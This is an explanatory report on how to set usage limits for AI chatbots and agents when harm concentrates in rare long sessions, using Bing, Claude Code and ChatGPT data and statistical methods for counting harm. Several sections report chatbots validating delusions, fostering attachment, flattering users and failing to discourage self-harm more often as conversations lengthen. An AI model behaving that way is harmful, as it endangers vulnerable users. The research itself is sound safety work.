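# Setting AI usage limits when harm is concentrated in rare sessions: typical-user data and tail measures

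## What a usage limit does and what a median can say about it

A usage limit is a rule that stops, slows or interrupts the use of an AI system after a set number of turns, minutes, messages or agent actions. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and an agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code. AI companies set such limits mainly because computing power is scarce and some long conversations go badly. Lawmakers are also interested in limits, especially time limits for minors. The people who set limits tend to know much more about typical use than about the rare sessions in which serious harm occurs, and it isn't clear how much they can infer about those sessions from typical use.

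An early case is Bing Chat, the conversational search tool that Microsoft opened to a limited group of testers in February 2023. It had no cap at first (Endicott, 2023, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post on the first seven days of testing, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or off its intended tone. Microsoft said that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the person writing to it. It added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, so most testers would never run into it.

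Days later Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. In its update announcing the cap, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reported that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users still complained, and within a week Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Its post on the increase, *The new Bing and Edge*, explained that the original cap was a response to "a handful of cases" of long, intricate chats that internal testing would not typically find. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, similarly defended the public trial in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), saying that laboratory testing can find only some problems.

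The cap rose further, to 10 turns a session and 120 a day on 8 March, 15 and 150 later that month, and then 20 and 200. On 1 June it rose to 30 and 300 (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

Microsoft could not have derived the number 5 from the usage figures alone. If most people finish within 5 turns, that supports a cap of 5, 6 or 30 equally well, and Microsoft reused the "vast majority" argument for a cap of 6. The 1% figure is more relevant to the problem. If each question and each reply counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, which is well inside the range where Bing had started to misbehave. But the figure only counts long chats and doesn't show how many of them went wrong. When Microsoft announced the cap, it also gave no reason for stopping chats at a third of the length at which it had reported problems.

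Improvements to the model seem to have been the main reason Microsoft later raised the cap. Mehdi justified the March increase to 10 turns by citing engineering progress on quality, in a post that Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) reproduced. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes one of the fixes, a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. By June, Microsoft allowed chats twice as long as those that had worried it in February.

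### Whom a limit stops and what it prevents

A percentile is the value below which a given share of sessions falls. If the 90th percentile of session length is 9 turns, nine in ten sessions are shorter than that. Usage percentiles show whom a limit will inconvenience. Predicting what harm it will prevent requires a risk curve, which gives the probability of harm in a session of each length. To estimate that curve, one has to count the harmful sessions at each length, which is harder than measuring how long sessions are.

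Suppose two chat services have the same distribution of session lengths, and each has 100 harmful sessions a month. On the first service, 90 of the harms happen in the first three turns, perhaps because people arrive with a dangerous request and get an answer. A 15-turn cap can prevent at most 10 harms on that service. On the second, 90 of the harms happen after the fifteenth turn, so the same cap could prevent up to 90, provided that users don't start a new session. Every usage percentile is the same on both services, and the cap inconveniences the same number of people on each.

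Microsoft's figures were still useful, because a cap that few people reach inconveniences few people. If trouble starts around turn 15 and hardly anyone gets that far, a cap at 15 is easy to defend even with an uncertain estimate of the risk. But that argument depends on knowing where the trouble starts, which Microsoft learned from the chats that went wrong. The cap also caused more dissatisfaction than "vast majority" suggests, since it met a backlash on social media, according to Endicott in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

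### Kinds of limit

A cap on turns per session limits the length of each conversation. When a Bing chat reached its fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and clear the context, the earlier text that the model processes along with each new message. Microsoft set the cap because it thought that a long context was confusing the model. Users could continue in a new session, and the daily limit of 50 turns allowed ten full sessions back to back. Through the later increases listed here, Microsoft kept the daily limit at ten times the session cap or slightly more.

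A daily quota, by contrast, limits a person's use across sessions, as does a time limit of the kind lawmakers have considered for minors. A session cap addresses the cause if the worry is a confused model, but if someone spends the whole evening with a chatbot, it does little more than make them click a button every few minutes.

Account rates cap how much an account can use within a set period. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its help page that its paid plans generally have a session limit that resets every five hours and a weekly limit. Anthropic calls only these "usage limits" and uses "length limits" for the maximum size of one conversation, though both are usage limits in the wider sense. Its "session" is a five-hour window that may contain many conversations, so figures about people hitting "session limits" don't measure long chats.

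For agents, the natural limit is on the length of a run, which is the number of minutes or actions an agent may continue for before a human has to step in.

### Rationing computing power and preventing harm

Many limits have nothing to do with harm. In July 2025 Anthropic told subscribers that it would add weekly limits from 28 August because of strain on capacity. It attributed the strain to account sharing, the resale of access, and people running Claude around the clock in the background. Anthropic's *Claude Code weekly rate limits* email estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of users and that most people would notice no difference. Willison (2025) quotes the company's announcement that one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

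For a limit like this, the share of users affected is the right measure. The scarce resource is use itself, so the distribution of use shows both the capacity that the limit frees and the people it restricts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports developers' objection that Anthropic was punishing more people for the actions of a few. That is a fair complaint, and one can at least examine it with the same data. Even for this kind of limit, a median would be of little help. The company needs to know about the top few percent of users, because a handful of accounts there can use as much computing power as a great many ordinary ones.

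Anthropic made a similar case in March 2026, when it began to count weekday peak-hour use more heavily against the five-hour limit. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes a post by an Anthropic engineer, who said about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would remove the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code, its coding agent, and double Claude Code's five-hour limits, citing new computing capacity. In October, the company dropped the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan but kept the weekly limits, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported.

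A company's reason for loosening a limit is a decent clue to the limit's purpose. Anthropic loosened its limit when it had more chips, and Microsoft loosened its cap when its model lost track of conversations less often. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its account of responsible AI practice for the product, also lists the cap among its mitigations for harm and misuse, next to content filters. The harm Microsoft described was fairly mild (repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone replies), but the same reasoning would apply to worse harm.

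Evidence that suits a capacity limit is not enough to justify a harm limit. The claim that a limit "will affect only 1% of sessions" describes how much it would disrupt use, but not how much harm it would prevent, because that 1% may contain nearly all of the harm or none of it.

### Median, mean and tail

The median, or 50th percentile, is the middle value when all sessions are sorted by length. The mean is the total length divided by the number of sessions, and a few very large values can pull it far from the median. For example, Anthropic found in a study of Claude Code, with data up to April 2026, that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Ten people who each use it for 20 hours have that average and a median of 20 hours. Nine people who each use it for three and a half hours and one whose agent runs for all 168 hours of the week have almost the same average, but a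 median of three and a half hours.

The tail is the rare, extreme end of a distribution, such as the longest sessions. A tail is heavy when it thins so slowly that a few extreme cases make up much of the total.

Take two invented chat services, each with a median session of about 3 turns. On the thin-tailed service, half of the sessions still going come to an end with every three further turns, so the share of sessions longer than *x* turns is (1/2)^(*x*/3). On the heavy-tailed service every session lasts at least 2 turns, and after that about 35% of sessions survive each doubling of length: 35% go past 4 turns, 12.5% past 8, a little over 4% past 16. The share longer than *x* turns is (2/*x*)^1.5. (Both formulas treat length as a smooth quantity, which is close enough for this purpose.)

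| | Thin-tailed service | Heavy-tailed service |
|---|---|---|
| Median session | 3 turns | 3 turns |
| Mean session | 4 turns | 6 turns |
| 99th percentile | 20 turns | 43 turns |
| 99.9th percentile | 30 turns | 200 turns |
| Share of all turns in the longest 1% of sessions | 6% | 22% |

Someone who had only the medians could not tell these services apart, and the means differ too little to cause concern. Yet a 30-turn cap would interrupt one session in a thousand on the thin-tailed service and about 17 in a thousand on the heavy-tailed one. The heavy-tailed service is more useful for thinking about limits, so it will be the running example.

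### A steady median and a moving tail

Claude Code provides a real case in which the middle and the tail of a distribution diverged. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed the agent's turns. A turn is the stretch of work between human inputs, and it ends when the agent finishes, the agent has a question or the user interrupts.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. By then, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 60 times as long as the median. A company that had set a 30-minute limit on agent runs in September would have interrupted fewer than one turn in a thousand at first and more than one in a thousand by January, and someone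 watching only the median would not have noticed the change.

Anthropic attributes the steady median to the product's fast growth, since newcomers tend to give the agent less freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The longest turns also grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the growth came not only from better models but also from experienced users trusting the agent with more.

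Anthropic measured how long turns lasted, not how much harm they caused, so the longer turns should not be read as more harmful. Experienced users approved more in advance but also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of the longest runs may be the best supervised. However, when discussing its reassuring figures on agents' actions in general, Anthropic warns that averages can obscure what happens at the frontier of risk and autonomy.

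The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks this probably changed the mix of sessions. Users returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work may also have changed it. The AI engineering newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound after the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

An influx of new users can lower a percentile without shortening any long turns. Suppose users start a million turns a day and 1,000 of them last longer than 45 minutes, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes. New users then add another million turns a day, all short. The long turns are now one in 2,000, so the 99.9th percentile drops, but there are still 1,000 a day. If the harm happens in long turns, the daily amount of harm hasn't changed either, so anyone using the tail to judge a limit needs the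 number of long turns as well as the percentile.

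## Counting harmful sessions and measuring how risk changes with length of use

A harmful session is one in which a defined harm occurs, as judged by a stated test. People can disagree about both the harm and the test. Counting suicide attempts, conversations that mention suicide, or replies that a clinician would call unsafe would give very different totals. Companies can usually find only the last two in their logs, because someone who attempts suicide may never return to the chat to report it.

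### Users, messages and conversations

The best-known counts come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave initial estimates for suicidal thinking, unusually strong attachment to the chatbot, and signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
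| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan.

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the percentages into numbers of people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Quoting the percentage makes the problem look small, while quoting the number of people makes it look large. Neither helps much in setting a usage limit without data on how long the sessions were.

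These numbers date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better test results in May 2026 but did not update the prevalence figures. An April article from the health news outlet STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), also used the old figures. By then ChatGPT had a different default model and OpenAI had changed how it handles such conversations, so current rates could well differ.

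The psychosis figure is one-seventh as large per message as per user. That ratio depends on how much affected users write and what share of their messages show signs of psychosis. If they write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs. If they write five times as much, about one in 35 does. The published figures fit both cases, but a cap on length would affect these users very differently in each.

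The share of users affected also depends on the one-week window. If the 0.07% who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week are the same people every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%, but if they are different people each week, it is about 3.6%.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, counted by conversation. It used automated classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. The researchers found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048%. They consider the 0.048% figure a probable lower bound, because people can act on a distorted belief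 without realising it, and those who do realise may not come back to say so.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. If a service gains a million programmers, its overall rate falls even if the number of relationship conversations with that potential stays the same.

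OpenAI's figures count distress, whether or not the session did harm. They include a person who mentions suicide and gets a kind reply and a helpline number, though the session may have helped them. To estimate the number of harmful sessions, one also needs the share of these conversations that the model handles badly. OpenAI published only the change in that share, an estimated fall of 65% to 80% in responses that don't meet its standards.

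Judging replies one at a time can also miss the harm. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic. Harm can also be visible only across several conversations, which is the reason OpenAI gives for adding "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones for a limited time. The conversation seems the natural unit to count when setting a cap on session length, but counting people and days would be better for a daily quota.

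### When most alarms are false

Companies can't read hundreds of millions of chats, so they rely on classifiers, which are often language models instructed to look for a particular sign. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless items it doesn't flag. When the sign is rare, the count can be badly wrong even if both measures are excellent.

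Suppose 0.05% of messages contain suicidal thoughts, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million messages contain 500 real cases, of which it flags 450. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,500 harmless messages, or about 1,000 false alarms. Only 31% of the flags are correct, and the raw flag rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate.

OpenAI describes this problem in a footnote, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The post doesn't give a sensitivity or specificity for its classifiers, so readers can't work out how far off the 0.05% figure might be.

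If the error rates are known, one can correct for them. The flag rate is the sensitivity times the true prevalence, plus the false alarm rate times the share of harmless messages. Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a standard tool in epidemiology:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00045 / 0.899, which gives back the 0.05%.

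The correction is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the real specificity were 99.95%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 0.106%, about double. If it were 99.85%, the formula would give a negative prevalence. The company could estimate the specificity by having people label harmless messages, but even 10,000 labels would leave an uncertainty of about ±0.06 percentage points, more than the prevalence itself. Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because the 50 missed cases are scattered among almost a million unflagged messages, and reviewers would have to read about 20,000 of those to find one.

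A simpler approach is to have people check every flag. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did this for two sensitive categories in the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The reviewers upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

The figure for suicidal thoughts, 85%, is far better than the 31% in the example, even though such messages were about as rare in these logs (69 of roughly 217,000 user messages, or 0.03%). The researchers had set a high threshold for a flag, which keeps false alarms down but misses more real cases. Reading the flagged messages can't show how many were missed, so 69 is best read as a minimum.

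Human judgement is also imperfect. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. At Anthropic, the classifier's rating was within one severity level of the human rating in over 95% of cases, which is good enough for comparing topics. But a moderate case that the classifier rates as severe also counts as within one level. When fewer than one conversation in a thousand is severe, such errors could make up a large share of the conversations counted as severe.

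Longer conversations also produce more false alarms. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, flagged a conversation if any message in it triggered the classifier, and they warn that this can produce extra false positives in long conversations. If a classifier raised one false alarm per thousand messages, it would flag about 1% of harmless 10-message conversations and 18% of harmless 200-message ones. A plot of flags against length would then show a steep rise even if longer conversations were no riskier.

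### When the count is zero

If a company reviews *n* independent sessions and finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful sessions is about 3/*n*, by the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harm in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

A thousand sessions without harm are compatible with a harm rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful sessions a day on a service with a million daily sessions. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% takes 6,000 sessions without harm, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million. The need for such large samples is one reason to also simulate deployments before release.

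A random sample gives a looser upper bound on the harm rate for long sessions because it includes few of them. In the running example, 1% of sessions go past 43 turns, so a random sample of 10,000 sessions will include about 100 of them. If no harm is found in the sample, the upper bound is 0.03% for all sessions but 3% for the long ones. Measuring risk in long sessions therefore requires sampling them deliberately.

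The rule also assumes that reviewers miss nothing and that the sessions are independent. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful sessions, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*. A thousand sessions from 20 people provide much less reassurance than a thousand sessions from a thousand people, since a person who is doing well today will probably be doing well tomorrow.

### From session logs to a risk curve

One can build the risk curve from the risk at each turn, which statisticians call the hazard. The hazard is the number of sessions that had their first harm on that turn divided by the number that reached it without earlier harm. If the hazards are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance that a session of *L* turns includes a harm is 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_L).

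Here is one month of the running example, with a million sessions and invented harms. Grouping the turns into bands keeps the counts large enough to use.

| Turns | Sessions that get this far | Turns taken in this band | First harms | Harms per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,000,000 | 3.17 million | 32 | 1 |
| 5–16 | 354,000 | 1.41 million | 28 | 2 |
| 17–64 | 44,000 | 0.71 million | 35 | 5 |
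| 65 or more | 5,500 | 0.71 million | 71 | 10 |

On these figures, a session that lasts 4 turns has a 0.004% chance of harm, while one that lasts 64 turns has about a 0.27% chance. The estimates are rough even with a million sessions, because another month with the same underlying risk could easily produce 18 or 38 harms in the second band instead of 28.

The risk per session would rise with length even if the risk per turn were constant. If every turn carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of harm, a 300-turn session would be about 100 times as likely to include a harm as a 3-turn session, because it has 100 times as many turns. So even if harms occur in long sessions, that doesn't show that a long session makes each turn more dangerous.

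The choice of limit depends on whether the risk per turn rises during a session. If it stays flat, ten sessions of 30 turns are as risky as one session of 300, so a session cap helps only if people end up talking less. If it rises, as Microsoft believed it did on Bing, the ten shorter sessions are safer.

### Four ways to get the curve wrong

Measured risk per turn can rise with session length because higher-risk people stay longer, even if no individual's risk changes. Suppose most people face a constant risk of 1 in 100,000 per turn and a vulnerable group faces a constant risk of 50 in 100,000. The vulnerable group accounts for 1% of sessions at the start but, because its members talk for longer, 20% of the sessions that pass turn 64. The measured risk per turn then rises about sevenfold, from about 1.5 to about 11 per 100,000. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing early and late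 turns for the same people, or at least for people who looked similar at the start. Even then, some people may be talking for longer because they have begun to get worse.

Drawing messages at random over-samples long sessions. In the running example, the median session has 3 turns, but half of all turns belong to sessions of more than 8 turns, and 22% belong to the longest 1% of sessions. An auditor who picks 1,000 turns at random and reads the conversation around each will get about 220 turns from that top 1%. This is useful for finding long conversations, but it gives a bad estimate of the share of sessions that go wrong unless the auditor weights each one by the inverse of its length. Per-message figures such as OpenAI's are skewed in the same way, because a user who sends 500 messages counts 100 times as much as one who sends five.

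Existing limits cut off the data. When Bing capped conversations at 30 turns, Microsoft's logs could not include a turn 31. A session that hits the cap should be counted at every turn up to the cap and then dropped, rather than treated as a conversation that ended naturally and harmlessly. Interventions that start because a chat is going badly are harder to correct for. OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. These measures may well help, but the late turns in its logs will show the risk with the measures in place, and perhaps mostly for the people who didn't need them.

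Finally, one person's use may be split over many sessions. The 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had 4,761 conversations, or about 250 each. The median conversation had only 14 messages, yet some of these people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. One of them saved a message meant to preserve the chatbot's personality and pasted it into new conversations. A curve based on session length would start again from zero with each of those conversations. The remedy is to link sessions by account and estimate a second curve, of risk against a person's total use over the past day or week, though this will still undercount the use of people with two accounts.

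### Long conversations and the model's safeguards

There is decent evidence that long conversations make models behave worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. The admission is credible because OpenAI has the best view of the problem, but it came without data, so it can't be used to estimate how risk changes with conversation length.

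Two months later OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations about self-harm and suicide. It tested them on a new set of difficult conversations, modelled on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. The real failure rate across all long chats could therefore be well below 5%. But the figure depends heavily on the test set. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score that rises by half must start at two thirds or lower, so the model must have been failing at least a third of the cases in that newer test. Both results show a model improving on hard tests, but they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary long sessions.

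The most direct experiment is by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They gave these excerpts to current models, asked for the next reply, and had another model judge it. They then repeated the test with earlier messages from the same conversation included. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the earlier messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them.

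Because the experimenters control how much history the model receives, this is evidence that adding history changes the model's behaviour, but the replay can't show what would have happened to a user. Some of the rise may come from a change in the mix of samples, since stretches from near the start of a conversation don't have 350 earlier messages to add.

A long history could make a model worse simply because it contains many bad replies to copy. Moore and colleagues accounted for this in a second analysis. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that built up a relationship with the user by about 6. It also lowered how often the model discouraged harm by about 4 points. They found no clear effect on flattery or on replies that actively helped someone do harm, so length seems to weaken only some safeguards.

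The replayed conversations came mostly from one older model, GPT-4o, and the tests left out the memory features of real products. The researchers also chose the excerpts because something had gone wrong in them. When they ran GPT-4o again on such excerpts, it gave delusional replies 50% of the time, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. They expected a drop from the selection alone, so a new model tested on known failures is likely to look better than the original even if it is no better.

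Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, studied much shorter conversations. They had a language model play users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania in 810 chats of up to 10 turns with nine chatbots. Concerning replies became more common as the chats went on, most steeply for simulated mania and psychosis.

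But the simulated users had instructions to draw out a failure. By turn 8 they had pressured the chatbot for longer and had perhaps found a better strategy, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of persistence. It also used models from 2025 or earlier, which ranged from uniformly safe to broadly concerning.

Chats varied around the average, and Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted them into four patterns: little risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and a rise followed by recovery. In chats with early escalation, the risk appeared after the first turn and persisted, so a cap of 10 or even 5 turns would have come too late to prevent it.

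Real conversations show a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality escalated, typically because the user sought validation, got it and built on it. When people handed over moral judgements or decisions about their lives, the problem was more often stable. These findings describe only conversations that classifiers had already flagged as bad, and they don't establish that length caused the escalation. Estimating a risk curve would also require data on all the long conversations that went fine.

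Harm may also lead to longer conversations. Moore and colleagues used the chat logs of delusional users to test whether a message's content predicted how much longer the conversation would continue. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient also predicted longer conversations. This is a correlation among 19 people who had all reported harm, with no comparison group. If the pattern is real, some of these conversations may have been long because they had already gone wrong, and a cap would then shorten the later part of the problem.

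### Heavy use and psychological harm

The main evidence on how use affects people, rather than models, comes from a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They concentrated on voice conversations and on people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. Even within that group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content, while a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. This evidence is correlational, and the emotional content it measures may be healthy.

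*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full report of a trial that was also part of the project. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. After adjustment for starting levels, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and saw less of other people.

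The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so the finding about time is a correlation and does not show that heavy use is harmful. Phang and colleagues found that people who began the study with less social contact later used the chatbot slightly more, which is the first of the traps above. The correlation between use and the change in social contact was −0.217, which accounts for under 5% of the variation.

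The random assignment affected how long people talked. Participants given the more engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those given text. But the voice also changed the character of the conversation, so the assignment can't isolate the effect of the extra minutes. The study had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became a little less lonely over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain the change.

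The larger problem for setting usage limits is that the trial included no one who talks to a chatbot for hours a day, the behaviour a time limit is most likely to target. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Extending the trial's slopes from half an hour to six hours a day would be guesswork. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have differed in ways that matter.

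A later pair of trials, by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, also gave clear results about the chatbot's manner but weaker ones about the amount of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder towards the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 people to talk to the model at different settings for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people with the warmer models were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Because the settings were randomly assigned, these differences are effects of the model's manner.

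The month of conversations did not discernibly improve wellbeing, and the warmer models did not measurably harm it. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

To study repeated use, Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with 1,506 others who had talked to the model only once. The odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end were twice as high among those who had used it for a month. The researchers did not randomise who entered which study, so this is also a correlation. If the model's manner drives attachment, changing the model could do more good than shortening sessions, and the trial gives better support for changing the model.

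The most serious outcomes appear only in case reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Four described a death by suicide, and job loss, hospital admission and broken relationships were common. Many of the people in the chat-log study came through the same group, so some cases may appear in both sources.

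Reports like these help in writing the test for a harmful session because they describe what the harms look like. As Morrin and colleagues themselves acknowledge, they can't show how common the harms are or whether the chatbot caused them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) likewise treats the causal link between chatbots and psychosis as not yet established. The survey didn't ask about intensive use systematically, so the fact that only 42 of the 185 reports mentioned it is weak evidence that most of the harm occurred without it. Among people who gave the length of their chatbot use, the median was 12 months. If harm builds up over a year, session length may be the wrong thing to measure.

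The risk at a given session length may also change over time. In the reports where people gave a month, most of the harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues say that this may just reflect the growing number of users. They also note that in April 2025 ChatGPT began to remember earlier chats and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If either change contributed, a session of a given length was riskier that summer than it had been the previous winter, and a company will have to estimate its risk curve again after a model update.

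## Working out whether heavy or ordinary use produces most of the harm

Long sessions can be much riskier than short ones and still produce little of the harm, because there are so few of them. To find out whether they do, one needs to know how common each length of session is and how risky it is. The total is

harmful sessions = *N* × [*p*(1)*r*(1) + *p*(2)*r*(2) + *p*(3)*r*(3) + …]

where *N* is the number of sessions, *p*(*L*) is the share of them that last *L* turns, and *r*(*L*) is the chance that a session of that length includes a harm. Usage logs give *p*, and *r* is the risk curve. For the share of harm that comes from long sessions, add up the terms above some length and divide by the whole sum. The median is a fact about *p* alone.

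### One median, three risk curves

In the running example, the share of sessions longer than *x* turns is still (2/*x*)^1.5, but from now on no session goes past 2,000 turns. This shape is called a Pareto distribution. The 1.5 is its tail index, α, which measures how fast the tail thins (a smaller α means a heavier tail). The ceiling hardly changes typical use. The median is still 2 × 2^(2/3), or about 3.2 turns, and the mean falls from 6 turns to 5.8. About 0.8% of sessions pass 50 turns, because (2/50)^1.5 is 0.008.

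Suppose the risk takes one of three forms. It might be flat, the same in every session regardless of length, perhaps because the harm depends on what the user asks for at the start. It might be constant per turn, so that a session's risk is proportional to its length. Or it might rise in proportion to the turn number, so that turn 100 is ten times as risky as turn 10. In that case, the total risk of a session of *L* turns is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *L*, which is roughly *L*²/2.

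With flat risk, sessions over 50 turns produce the same share of harm as their share of sessions, 0.8%. For the other two, treat length as a smooth quantity. The number of sessions near length *x* is then proportional to *x*^−2.5. Multiplying by a risk proportional to *x* gives *x*^−1.5, and adding that up from length *a* to length *b* gives a total proportional to 1/√*a* − 1/√*b*. So the share from sessions over 50 turns is

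(1/√50 − 1/√2000) / (1/√2 − 1/√2000) = 0.119 / 0.685 = 17%

With rising risk, the multiplier is *x*², the product is *x*^−0.5, and the total is proportional to √*b* − √*a*:

(√2000 − √50) / (√2000 − √2) = 37.65 / 43.31 = 87%

| Risk curve | Median session | Share of harm from sessions over 50 turns | Average risk of those sessions, compared with shorter ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3.2 turns | 0.8% | the same |
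| Constant per turn | 3.2 turns | 17% | 26 times as high |
| Rising with each turn | 3.2 turns | 87% | about 830 times as high |

The last column gives a quick test. Sessions of up to 50 turns outnumber longer ones by about 124 to one, so the longer ones produce most of the harm only if they are on average more than 124 times as risky. They average 127 turns and the shorter ones average under 5, so they would be 26 times as risky if the risk per turn were the same in both. The risk per turn would therefore have to be only about five times as high in the longer sessions for them to produce most of the harm.

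For distributions like this one, if a session's risk grows as *L*^*k*, the longest sessions produce most of the harm when *k* is greater than α, and ordinary sessions produce most of it when *k* is smaller. When the two are equal, every doubling of length contributes the same amount of harm. In the running example, that happens when the risk per turn grows with the square root of the turn number, and sessions over 50 turns then produce 53% of the harm. The share was also about half in the previous section's invented month, where the risk per turn rose in steps from 1 to 10 per 100,000.

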